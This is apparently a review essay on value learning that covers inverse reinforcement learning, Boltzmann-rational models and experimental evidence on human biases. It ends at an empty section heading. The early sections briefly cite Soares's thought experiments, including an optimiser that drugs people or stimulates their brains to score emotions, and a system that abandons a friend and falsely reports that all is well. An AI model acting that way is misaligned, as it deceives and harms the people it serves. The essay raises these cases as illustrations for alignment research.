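# Human error, bias and false information in learning values from human behaviour

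## How values are inferred from behaviour, and where human error enters

Value learning means building a system that infers what people want from data about them and acts on that estimate, instead of giving the system a fixed goal. The data may be a recording of an expert driver's steering and braking, a log of clicks on a website, or a set of judgements about which of two answers is better.

People do not reliably do what serves their own aims. They choose differently from one day to the next for no particular reason, repeat the same mistake for years, and act on wrong or outdated information. A system that treats every choice as a sign of what the person wants will learn the mistakes along with the values. To separate the two, it needs a model of how people make mistakes as well as a model of what they might want.

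### Why learn goals instead of writing them down

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argued that writing a goal by hand for a very capable machine is difficult and perhaps impossible. His opening example is a superintelligent system told to find a process that clears cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, wrecking the biosphere to make room for robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people to experiment on.

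Adding the missing prohibitions blocks particular actions but leaves the system maximising the same quantity. Soares illustrates this with a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard once made: train a simple recogniser of happy faces and voices, then build a system that brings about as many recognised emotions as it can. The highest score would come from vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls. If the programmers insist on real humans, the system can score well by drugging them, and if drugs are forbidden, it can directly stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. Hibbard later accepted the objection. The problem is close to a theorem about linear programming, where the best solution sits at a corner of the space of possibilities. Optimising for a goal that omits some variables tends to push those variables to extremes, and some of them will be things people care about.

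Most of this is thought experiment about machines far more powerful than any that existed in 2015. Soares gives one small, real example. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm made a makeshift radio out of the tracks on its circuit board and amplified signals from nearby machines, a solution that none of the humans involved had considered.

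He proposes a solution by analogy. Nobody can write down a formal rule for recognising a cat in a video, yet a program can learn to recognise cats from examples, so perhaps a program can learn what is valuable from examples too. The argument for learning also applies to systems that are not superintelligent. Abbeel and Ng had already made it for driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Drivers care about speed, comfort and distance from other cars, and it is hard to state exactly how to trade these off, but an expert can show how to drive.

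### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the formal version of learning from demonstrations, which are records of a person doing a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each situation or action a numerical value, and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. IRL reverses this process. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

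There is a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a transition function *T(s′ | s, a)*, which gives the probability of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Steinhardt and Evans use the example of a car in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and *T* describes how the car moves. The reward function *R* assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. A policy *π* specifies what the person does in each state.

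*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a pair *(p, R)*. The reward function *R* represents what the person values, and the planner *p* maps it to a policy *π*, which describes what the person does, so that *p(R) = π*. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A learner that observes *π* must assume something about *p* to infer *R*.

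Ng and Russell's assumption was that the planner is perfect. Even then the answer is rarely unique, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed in 2007 that the learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it with Bayes' theorem. If *D* is the record of observed states and actions, then

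$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The last term is the prior, which represents the learner's assumptions about *R* before it sees any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no opinion, a prior concentrated near zero for tasks in which most states do not matter, and one with peaks at high and low values for tasks with a few clear goals. The middle term is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if *R* were the true reward function. The posterior on the left is the learner's belief about *R* after seeing the behaviour. A reward function has a high posterior probability if it was plausible beforehand and would make the person's actions likely.

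Human error enters through the likelihood, since nobody can say how probable an action is under *R* without saying how people with reward function *R* behave. The usual answer is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}$$

Here *Q_R(s, a)* is the total reward the person can expect from taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir call this parameter α and describe it as the learner's confidence in the person's ability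 to choose well. They also assume that the person is trying to maximise reward rather than exploring, and that the person's policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets the learner multiply the probabilities of the separate actions to get the likelihood of the whole record.

With only two options the formula reduces to a single curve in the difference between their values:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (u_A - u_B)}}$$

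The same curve underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still describes the curve as the standard model of human decision-making in this method.

The Boltzmann model is popular for decent reasons. It treats a slip as unlikely but possible, whereas a learner that assumes a perfect planner cannot account for even one. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several earlier experiments in which the model predicted human actions well or supported accurate learning from human demonstrations. But the model is an odd description of a fallible person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that to choose in exact proportion to the exponential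 of value, a person would have to know the value of every option perfectly and then add noise. The model therefore does not describe someone who cannot work out those values.

### One choice, three kinds of error

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between options A and B, and A is worth 1 more than B under the person's own reward function. The learner estimates this gap from the choices, assuming the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

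If the person does choose that way, they pick A in 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, of the choices. The other 27% are random errors with no consistent direction. The learner inverts the curve at 73% to recover a gap of 1. After a hundred choices, its estimate will typically have a margin of error of about 0.44 either way. After ten thousand, the margin is a tenth of that, and the estimate continues to converge on the true gap as more data is added.

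Even a wrong guess about the amount of noise does limited harm here. If the person's real β is 0.5, they choose A 62% of the time, and the learner, still assuming β = 1, infers a gap of 0.5. That is half the true gap, but A still ranks higher. This holds throughout the model because choices depend on β and the reward only through their product. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a demonstrator with a different level of randomness from the one assumed is equivalent to a demonstrator with a rescaled reward function. If the mistake about β is the same for every choice, every gap shrinks or grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. With limited data, the direction of the mistake has some effect. In simulated gridworlds (small maps that an agent crosses square by square), the experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement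 Learning* (2026) favoured slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality over overestimating it.

A systematic bias is a departure from good choice in a consistent direction. Suppose the person also has a bias that makes them undervalue A by 1.5 every time. Their true reward function has not changed, and A is still worth 1 more. But they now choose as if A were worth 0.5 less, and pick it only 38% of the time.

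The learner will get this wrong, with increasing confidence. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses, a true one (A is better by 1) and a false one (B is better by 0.5). Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, each choice of A multiplies the odds for the true hypothesis by about 1.9, and each choice of B multiplies the odds for the false one by about 2.3. If the person chooses A in 4 of 10 choices, the false hypothesis leads by about 11 to 1. If the person chooses A in 38 of 100, it leads by roughly 500 billion to 1. A learner that considers every possible gap also gets it wrong. Its estimate settles at −0.5 (B is better by 0.5), and the margin around that figure narrows just as it did around the correct one.

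No positive β corrects the inference. In the Boltzmann model, a person chooses the better option at least half the time, however noisy their choices, so a learner using the model must conclude from a rate of 38% that B is better. This is misspecification, meaning that the learner's model cannot represent how the person really chooses. Horter and colleagues identify the same problem with a fixed β, which treats every departure from the reward function as uniform noise. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a related point about demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the objective: "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

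A smaller bias would be harder to notice. If it took 0.5 off A instead of 1.5, the person would pick A 62% of the time, which is exactly the rate of the unbiased person with β = 0.5. The two people differ in how they err and leave identical records. (Behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a value either, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove.)

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give a more realistic example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that treats human error only as random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take would settle the question, but that knowledge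 has to come from outside the record of behaviour.

The remaining kind of error is false belief, in which a person acts on wrong or missing information, however well they reason. Suppose the person weighs A and B without bias but has read, wrongly, that A has a defect that would make it worth 1.5 less. The person picks A 38% of the time, and the learner again concludes that B is better. The recorded choices look the same as those produced by the bias. But correcting the misinformation returns the rate to 73%, whereas a bias in how the person weighs options can persist even when the person knows all the facts.

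| What is going on | How often the person picks A | Gap the learner infers (truth: +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random error as the learner assumes, β = 1 | 73% | +1 |
| More random error than the learner assumes, β = 0.5 | 62% | +0.5 |
| Systematic bias of 1.5 against A | 38% | −0.5 |
| False belief that costs A 1.5 | 38%, then 73% after correction | −0.5, then +1 from new choices |

In the notation of IRL, a false belief concerns the state or the transition function, so the person plans for a world that differs from the one they act in. IRL leaves no room for such beliefs when it assumes, as it typically does, that the demonstrator acts on an accurate and complete picture of the task (*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, 2025). Yet Russell's original definition of the problem, which Ramachandran and Amir quote, included measurements of the agent's sensory inputs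 as well as its behaviour. Soares gives an example of what could follow from leaving beliefs out. A system that must get its operator's friend into hiding could instead abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the operator and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer this to having the friend safely hidden, but would be appalled on learning the facts.

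### What a learner has to know about error

Researchers who work on value learning know that humans err, and their papers usually say so in the introduction, citing a famous work of psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann write that people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, cite Tversky and Kahneman, and mention time-inconsistency, loss aversion and "hundreds of others" without listing them. Shah and colleagues refer to a "rich literature". Seven years later, Horter and colleagues open with Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, in which most people judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

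For the purpose of showing that systematic error exists, such citations are enough. They do not supply what the likelihood needs. In the example, "people are biased against options like A" would be a true statement and a nearly useless one, because a learner cannot correct for it without a number, and the number has to be right for this person and this choice. Evidence on human error is therefore useful to a learner to the extent that it gives four things:

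1. The form of the error, precise enough to write as part of a planner. A bias might take a fixed amount off A, or a fixed proportion, or an amount that grows with the delay before A arrives. These predict different choices as soon as the options change.
2. Its size. With a true gap of 1, a bias of 0.5 leaves the learner's ranking intact and a bias of 1.5 reverses it.
3. Its spread between people. Suppose the average bias of 1.5 comes from half the population having a bias of 3 and the other half none. Adding 1.5 back for everybody would credit the unbiased half with a gap of 2.5, and would still leave the learner believing that the biased half prefer B.
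4. The range of situations in which it occurs. Some people who choose A 38% of the time do so because B really is worth 0.5 more to them. A learner that applies the correction where the bias is absent will decide that they prefer A by 1, and so will have manufactured the very kind of error it was meant to remove.

The assumption that a person plans in the same way across tasks may be the hardest to satisfy. Shah and colleagues think it is reasonable for variations of one task. But they think the same person is likely to have different biases in different tasks, because people learn rules of thumb specific to each domain. If so, we cannot assume that a figure from a laboratory study of gambles also holds for driving or medicine.

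Earlier papers addressed parts of this gap. *Data for IRL* lists what a learner's data must contain, including data from many contexts and many people, and says that unknown false beliefs make learning human values impossible. Its list mainly concerns evidence about values, rather than the evidence about mistakes that the four requirements above call for. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued that only experiments on people can resolve the uncertainties about human rationality and bias. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) warned about such experiments because several fields have found that strikingly few of their published results replicate. It proposed identifying the findings on which a theory of human values would rest and replicating those first. The warning applies to all four requirements, because an effect that disappears on repetition has no size to report.

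Much of the field's testing does not produce this sort of evidence. Ramachandran and Amir used two programs as demonstrators. One had not finished learning its task, and the other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Simulated people are convenient because the experimenter knows their true reward function, but they have only the flaws the experimenter gave them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from people's preferences. In that work, researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with human participants other than themselves.

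*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) notes that accurately modelling human choice remains an open research problem after decades of cognitive science, neuroscience and behavioural economics, and asks how accurate the model has to be. A rough estimate of a bias could be good enough where the options are far apart in value. In the example, adding anything more than 0.5 back to A would restore the right order, but recovering the correct gap requires adding the full 1.5. Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn the biases from scratch, but wrote that if the possible biases were known in advance, using that knowledge "would certainly be the superior choice".

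## What experiments show about errors in choice

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on choice for more than half a century, so a learner that needs the form, size, spread and range of a human error can start from their results. In most of these experiments, people choose between sums of money, because the experimenter can then set the amounts, odds and delays exactly. Some errors follow a precise formula and appear in nearly every country where researchers have tested for them, while other equally famous errors almost disappear when the questions change slightly.

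### The same question asked twice

For *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions, several days apart. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, beside a list of sure amounts, and the student indicated which amounts they preferred to the gamble. A finer list then narrowed this to a cash equivalent, the sure amount the student found as good as the gamble. Each student valued six of the gambles again in a different session. The correlation between the first and second cash equivalents averaged 0.55 across students.

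If the noise was about the same in both sessions, that figure means lasting differences between the students accounted for 55% of the variation in their answers and noise for the other 45%. Answers to different gambles of the same type had an average correlation of 0.41, so repeating a question produced only slightly more agreement than asking a similar one. These data already excluded some inconsistent answers, because the computer rejected an answer and repeated the problem when a student accepted a smaller sum than one they had just turned down.

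Simple choices between two gambles are also unstable. In *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (1989), Colin Camerer gave the same people some pairs twice, and they switched their choice about 32% of the time. If the two answers are independent, and everyone has the same chance of picking the gamble they prefer, that chance is about 80%. The Boltzmann-rational model can fit this rate, and a learner can compensate for the errors by observing more choices.

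### Choice under risk

In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, people weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky put together a set of simple money gambles on which most people did something else, and proposed prospect theory to explain the pattern. The 1992 version has the numbers in it. People value an outcome *x* as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they have now:

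$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

They also replace each probability *p* with a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. All these values are medians across the 25 students.

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar matter a little less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is 2.25, which means that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The weighting function inflates small probabilities and deflates large ones, so a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%. The students' raw answers show the same distortion. Their median cash equivalent for a 5% chance of $100 was $14, nearly three times the average payout, and for a 95% chance it was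 only $78. Their attitude to risk reversed for losses. A 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, while a 95% chance was only as bad as a sure loss of $84. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the full pattern across gains and losses.

Now take an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. On average the gamble gains 25. Under the 1992 parameters, the gain has a value of 150^0.88 = 82.2 and the loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5. The decision weight for a probability of one half is 0.421 for gains and 0.454 for losses. The total is

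$$0.421 \times 82.2 - 0.454 \times 129.5 = 34.6 - 58.8 = -24.2,$$

so the person turns the gamble down. A learner that saw the refusal and assumed expected utility with money as the measure of value would conclude that the person did not want the money, or had made a large slip.

The formula does not exactly reproduce the students' answers. The students gave a median answer of $202 when asked how much they would need to win to accept an even chance of losing $100. With their own median parameters, the formula predicts $274. Matching the $202 with the same exponents and weights requires lowering λ from 2.25 to 1.72. So λ has meaning only as part of the formula, and a learner cannot use 2.25 on its own as a general exchange rate between gains and losses.

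Decision weights can also lead people to contradict themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave 98 Stanford students a set of choices about a football game, and paid a random tenth of them according to one of their choices. In one problem, students could take a sure $10 or a bet that paid $10 if Stanford failed to win, $30 if it won by up to ten points and nothing if it won by more. Most (64%) took the sure $10. Another problem removed the $10 that both options paid if Stanford failed to win. The difference between the options stayed the same, but 66% now chose the bet on $30. A Boltzmann-rational chooser guided by expected utility would have picked the safer option equally often in both problems.

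#### Forty years later, in 19 countries

The 1979 study had between 64 and 141 respondents for each item, most of them students or university staff. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of its 20 items with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They changed only the currencies and required everyone to answer every item. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* reports that 16 of the 17 items replicated in the pooled data, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts, which are pairs of items that together reveal a departure from expected utility theory. This is a far better replication record than most famous results in psychology have.

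However, when the effects were measured separately in each country, 77% were weaker than in 1979. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices, but expected utility theory could account for 44%, leaving 47% that only prospect theory explains. People also differed in how many of their choices fitted prospect theory but broke expected utility theory. The most common number was five. In another large replication, with mostly less numerate participants, the most common number was two, and nobody showed all nine of the departures tested. Age, gender and other demographic variables did not consistently predict how people would choose, so a learner could not use them to decide whom to correct.

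The weakest result concerned the reflection effect, in which people are cautious about gains but gamble to avoid losses. One contrast testing for it replicated in only 16% of the countries and another in 63%. In the contrast that failed in the pooled data, people split almost evenly over both the gains and the losses, so, as Ruggeri and colleagues point out, there was no preference to reverse. Results also varied by type of participant, with all 13 contrasts replicating among the unpaid volunteers.

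A related effect, framing, has held up better. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman made famous, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain outcome and one that saves either everybody or nobody. They choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. One explanation is that the usual wording states only half of each outcome. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that the effect remained when the descriptions stated both halves.

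Some related classic findings have replicated less well. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman reported that 68% of people would make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so when the calculator cost $125. A registered replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, found 11% and 7%, a difference that chance could explain. It also confirmed that people who have lost a theatre ticket are less willing to buy another than people who have lost the same amount in cash, but the gap was 13 percentage points (77% against 90%), compared with 42 in 1981.

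### How large loss aversion is

The loss aversion coefficient, λ, has been the most widely used number in prospect theory. Researchers in finance still set it to 2.25 in their simulations, although that estimate comes from 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The average λ is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

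That narrow interval describes the average study, but individual studies vary much more. Brown and colleagues fitted a distribution in which about 95% of papers would have an underlying λ between 0.9 and 3.8. They also recorded design features, such as whether the participants were students or the rewards were real, but these explained little of the variation.

Loss aversion also varies between individuals, and a few people with high values pull the average up. In the 85 cases where a study reported both the mean and the median λ of its participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A learner that assumed everyone had the mean λ would overestimate most people's loss aversion.

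Other ways of selecting studies give lower figures. Neumann and Böckenholt, in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Product Choice* (2014), estimated 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (2018), fitted one model to the raw data from 17 articles and got 1.31. The difference is large enough to change predictions. With the other parameters kept at their 1992 values, the model predicts that a person accepts the even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 if λ is below 1.32, so they would refuse at 1.955 and narrowly accept at 1.31.

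Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the questions. Many studies offer a list of gambles with the same gain and a range of losses, most of them smaller than the gain. One such list pairs a $100 gain with losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. The analyst estimates loss aversion, λ, by dividing the gain by the smallest loss that the person refuses. Somebody who refuses all four gambles gets a λ of 10, and those who refuse fewer get 4, 2, 1.33 or 0. These five scores average 3.47, so a group of people who answered at random would look strongly loss averse. Random errors average out only when the questions allow as much error in one direction as in the other. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, use this calculation to argue that the method turns noise into apparent bias.

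They tested this first with the original lists and found the usual result: only 23% of 400 participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. In a new study with 401 participants, they balanced the list so that the losses ran from $4 to $8 around a gain of $6, and put the items in random order. Now 51% accepted the same bet, and the average λ was 0.92. Over five studies with balanced lists and 2,001 participants, loss aversion was absent for small sums, slight at an average loss of $40 (λ = 1.16) and clear at $100 (λ = 1.54). FORRT records the replication of *Moderating Loss Aversion*, the 2020 study whose lists they reused, as mixed. That seems fair, because the finding held with the original lists but disappeared for small sums when the lists were balanced.

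This complicates value learning. If λ grows with the stakes, a model that treats it as a constant multiplier has the wrong form. If acceptance of one bet can move from 23% to 51% depending on the other items on the list, the learner also needs data on what else the person was considering.

### Choice over time

Delay distorts choices as well. In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur fitted the choices of pigeons with a simple formula that researchers have since applied to people. A reward of amount *A* that arrives after a delay *D* has the present value

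$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where *k* measures impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting. It differs from the exponential discounting of standard economics, which takes off the same proportion for every day of waiting.

Suppose a person with *k* = 0.2 per day can have 100 dollars or wait one more day for 110 dollars. If the 100 is available now, it is worth 100 to them and the 110 is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so they take the 100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the 100 is worth 100/7 = 14.3 and the 110 is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so they prefer to wait. If they plan to wait for the 110, they will want to abandon the plan once the 100 is less than five days away. An exponential discounter never reverses their preference like this, because the extra day reduces the value by the same proportion whenever it comes.

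Economists mostly use a different formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, describe it as ordinary exponential discounting with an added present-bias factor, which multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate. This factor is usually written β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter β, so it is written *b* here. At *b* = 1 there is no present bias. The smaller *b* is, the more the person favours immediate rewards.

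Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated *b* at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The bias for real effort, such as doing a tedious task now or later, lies between the figures for money and consumption.

The effect of these numbers on the 100 and 110 dollars is easy to work out, ignoring ordinary discounting over a single day:

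| Offer | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.750 | *b* = 0.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100 against 91.7: takes 100 | 100 against 82.5: takes 100 | 100 against 103.2: waits |
| 100 in 3 days or 110 in 4 | 62.5 against 61.1: takes 100 | 75 against 82.5: waits | 93.8 against 103.2: waits |
| 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 | 14.3 against 15.3: waits | 75 against 82.5: waits | 93.8 against 103.2: waits |

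The average present bias for money is too weak to produce the textbook reversal, which requires *b* to be below 0.909, but the average for other rewards is strong enough. The form of the bias matters as well as its size. In the middle row, a hyperbolic discounter is still impatient about a reward three days away, while a quasi-hyperbolic one no longer is. A learner that assumes the wrong formula could fit the choices about today and tomorrow perfectly and still mispredict the choice about Thursday and Friday.

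What counts as "now" is also uncertain. Imai and colleagues analysed 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles on experiments in which participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later payment. They found present bias on average, modest over-reporting of it and wide variation between estimates. In studies that paid money, the estimates depended on how long participants had to wait for the supposedly immediate payment. Imai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially weakened the bias.

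Few studies follow the same individuals across different rewards. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, did so with 697 low-income high school students in China. When the students decided on the day of the earlier payment instead of in advance, they took 7% more money and 4.2% more food early. The bias was no weaker for money than for food, contrary to what the meta-analysis would suggest. Cheung and colleagues suggest that people on higher incomes may have fewer problems of self-control, which would explain why some careful studies find no present bias for money. An individual's bias for one reward was moderately correlated with their bias for the other, so a measurement with money helps predict how the same person will behave with food, but not well enough to replace a measurement with food. Oddly, the money measure predicted the students' weight,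 drinking, smoking and school results better than the food measure did.

### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that a person has just considered and that pulls their next judgement towards it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Although the digits carried no information about the products, students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

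A threefold difference would be alarming for a system that infers values from what people will pay, but later experiments found much smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), used the same kind of manipulation and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries.

Anchoring of factual estimates, by contrast, has replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychology experiments with 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in total. Four anchoring questions asked for quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, after giving a figure that was far too high or far too low. All four effects replicated, and they were larger than in the original study by Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), where the typical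 estimate moved by about half the distance between the low and high anchors.

The difference may come from what people already know. Few can say how high Everest is, and a suggested figure might be a hint, whereas most have some idea of what a keyboard costs. Even in the 2003 experiment, the students' prices kept a sensible order, with the better of two similar products fetching more whatever the digits were. It would follow that comparisons between options are safer evidence of values than prices are, at least where anchors are about. (Whether somebody whose price depends on an anchor had a definite value beforehand, and so has made a mistake at all, is a separate question.)

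### The planning fallacy

Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who misses a paper deadline. Real students make similar errors. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even their forecasts assuming that everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged only 49 days.

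The students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. In Shah's example, that ratio would turn the expected two weeks into 23 days, which is still within the month before the deadline. A learner that corrected only for the average overrun therefore could not explain the missed deadline as a mistake, and might conclude that the student did not mind being late. It would also need to know how much overruns vary, and 37 theses provide little evidence about that.

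The ratio also does not carry over to other kinds of work. Roy and Christenfeld, in *Effect of Task Length on Remembered and Predicted Duration* (2008), found that people underestimate the time they need for long tasks but overestimate it for short ones. A correction that lengthened every estimate would make the estimates for short tasks worse. The planning fallacy is probably the error in this section that most readers recognise in themselves, but there is no agreed formula for it to put into a planner.

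### Large datasets and general predictors

Each of these experiments isolates one error, but a real choice may involve several at once. Some researchers have therefore collected very large numbers of choices and used machine learning to find patterns in them. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues did this for gambles in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They gathered online participants' choices on nearly 10,000 problems, where earlier datasets had a few hundred at most, and trained neural networks with different restrictions. For example, one network could learn any value function but had to use true probabilities, and another could also learn any function for weighting probabilities.

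With enough data, the restricted networks learned curves much like those of prospect theory. Networks that could use the whole problem predicted choices better, so people do not seem to apply one fixed pair of curves to every gamble. The best interpretable model mixed two value functions and two weighting functions, and shifted between them depending on the problem. This is evidence against building a learner with one λ and one γ for each person.

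*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared the dataset with data from laboratory studies. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, online participants split their choices more evenly than laboratory participants did, probably because their choices were noisier, perhaps because they paid less attention. A network trained on the laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added a model of this noise. A network trained on such an online dataset therefore partly learns how online participants answer surveys, and its lessons may not be general even if the dataset is large.

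Binz, Akata and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt with Centaur, which they introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks that range from gambling to memory and learning. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than the specialised models psychologists had built for the task. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

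Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what follows from that. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people manage about seven. Namazova and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), had it generate whole sequences of choices by itself. Centaur had predicted each next choice accurately when it was given a real person's earlier choices, but its own sequences drifted away from human behaviour. Liu and Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always pick one particular option. Centaur often kept choosing as the participants had in the original task, which suggests that it relied more on regularities in the answers than on understanding the task.

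A value learner could use a model like Centaur to check whether its own account of human choice predicts what people do, but the model cannot supply that account. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, Centaur estimates the policy π, and the learner still has to divide π into what the person wants and how the person errs.

### How usable the evidence is

In the table, "good" means a learner could use the evidence roughly as it stands, "fair" means the learner would need to allow a wide margin of uncertainty, and "poor" means the learner would be guessing. The scores do not cover skilled people working in their own field, who may err differently.

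| Error | Form | Size | Spread between people | Range of situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Good: a noise term such as the Boltzmann curve | Fair: correlation of 0.55 between repeated answers; about a third of choices switch | Poor: few repeated measurements of the same person | Poor: mostly gambles, with more noise online |
| Probability weighting | Good: a curve with one parameter | Fair: mostly weaker than in 1979 | Fair: common, but few people show every departure | Fair: 19 countries, all with money gambles |
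| Reflection effect | Fair: caution about gains, risk-taking over losses | Poor: close to zero for some gambles | Poor: varies with the type of participant | Poor: one test succeeded in 16% of countries |
| Loss aversion | Fair: a multiplier, which may grow with the stakes | Fair: averages from 1.31 to 1.96 | Poor: a few very high values distort the mean | Poor: absent for small sums in balanced lists |
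| Present bias | Fair: two formulas that disagree about the near future | Good: 0.94 for money, 0.75 for other rewards | Fair: moderate correlation between money and food | Fair: depends on the reward and on how immediate it is |
| Anchoring | Fair: a pull towards the anchor | Fair for factual estimates, poor for prices | Poor: the studies compare groups | Poor: strong for unfamiliar quantities, weak for ordinary goods |
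| Planning fallacy | Poor: no agreed formula | Poor: 1.6 times the prediction, from 37 theses | Poor: about 30% finished on time, but little is known about the rest | Poor: reverses for short tasks |

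## What skilled people get wrong in their own work

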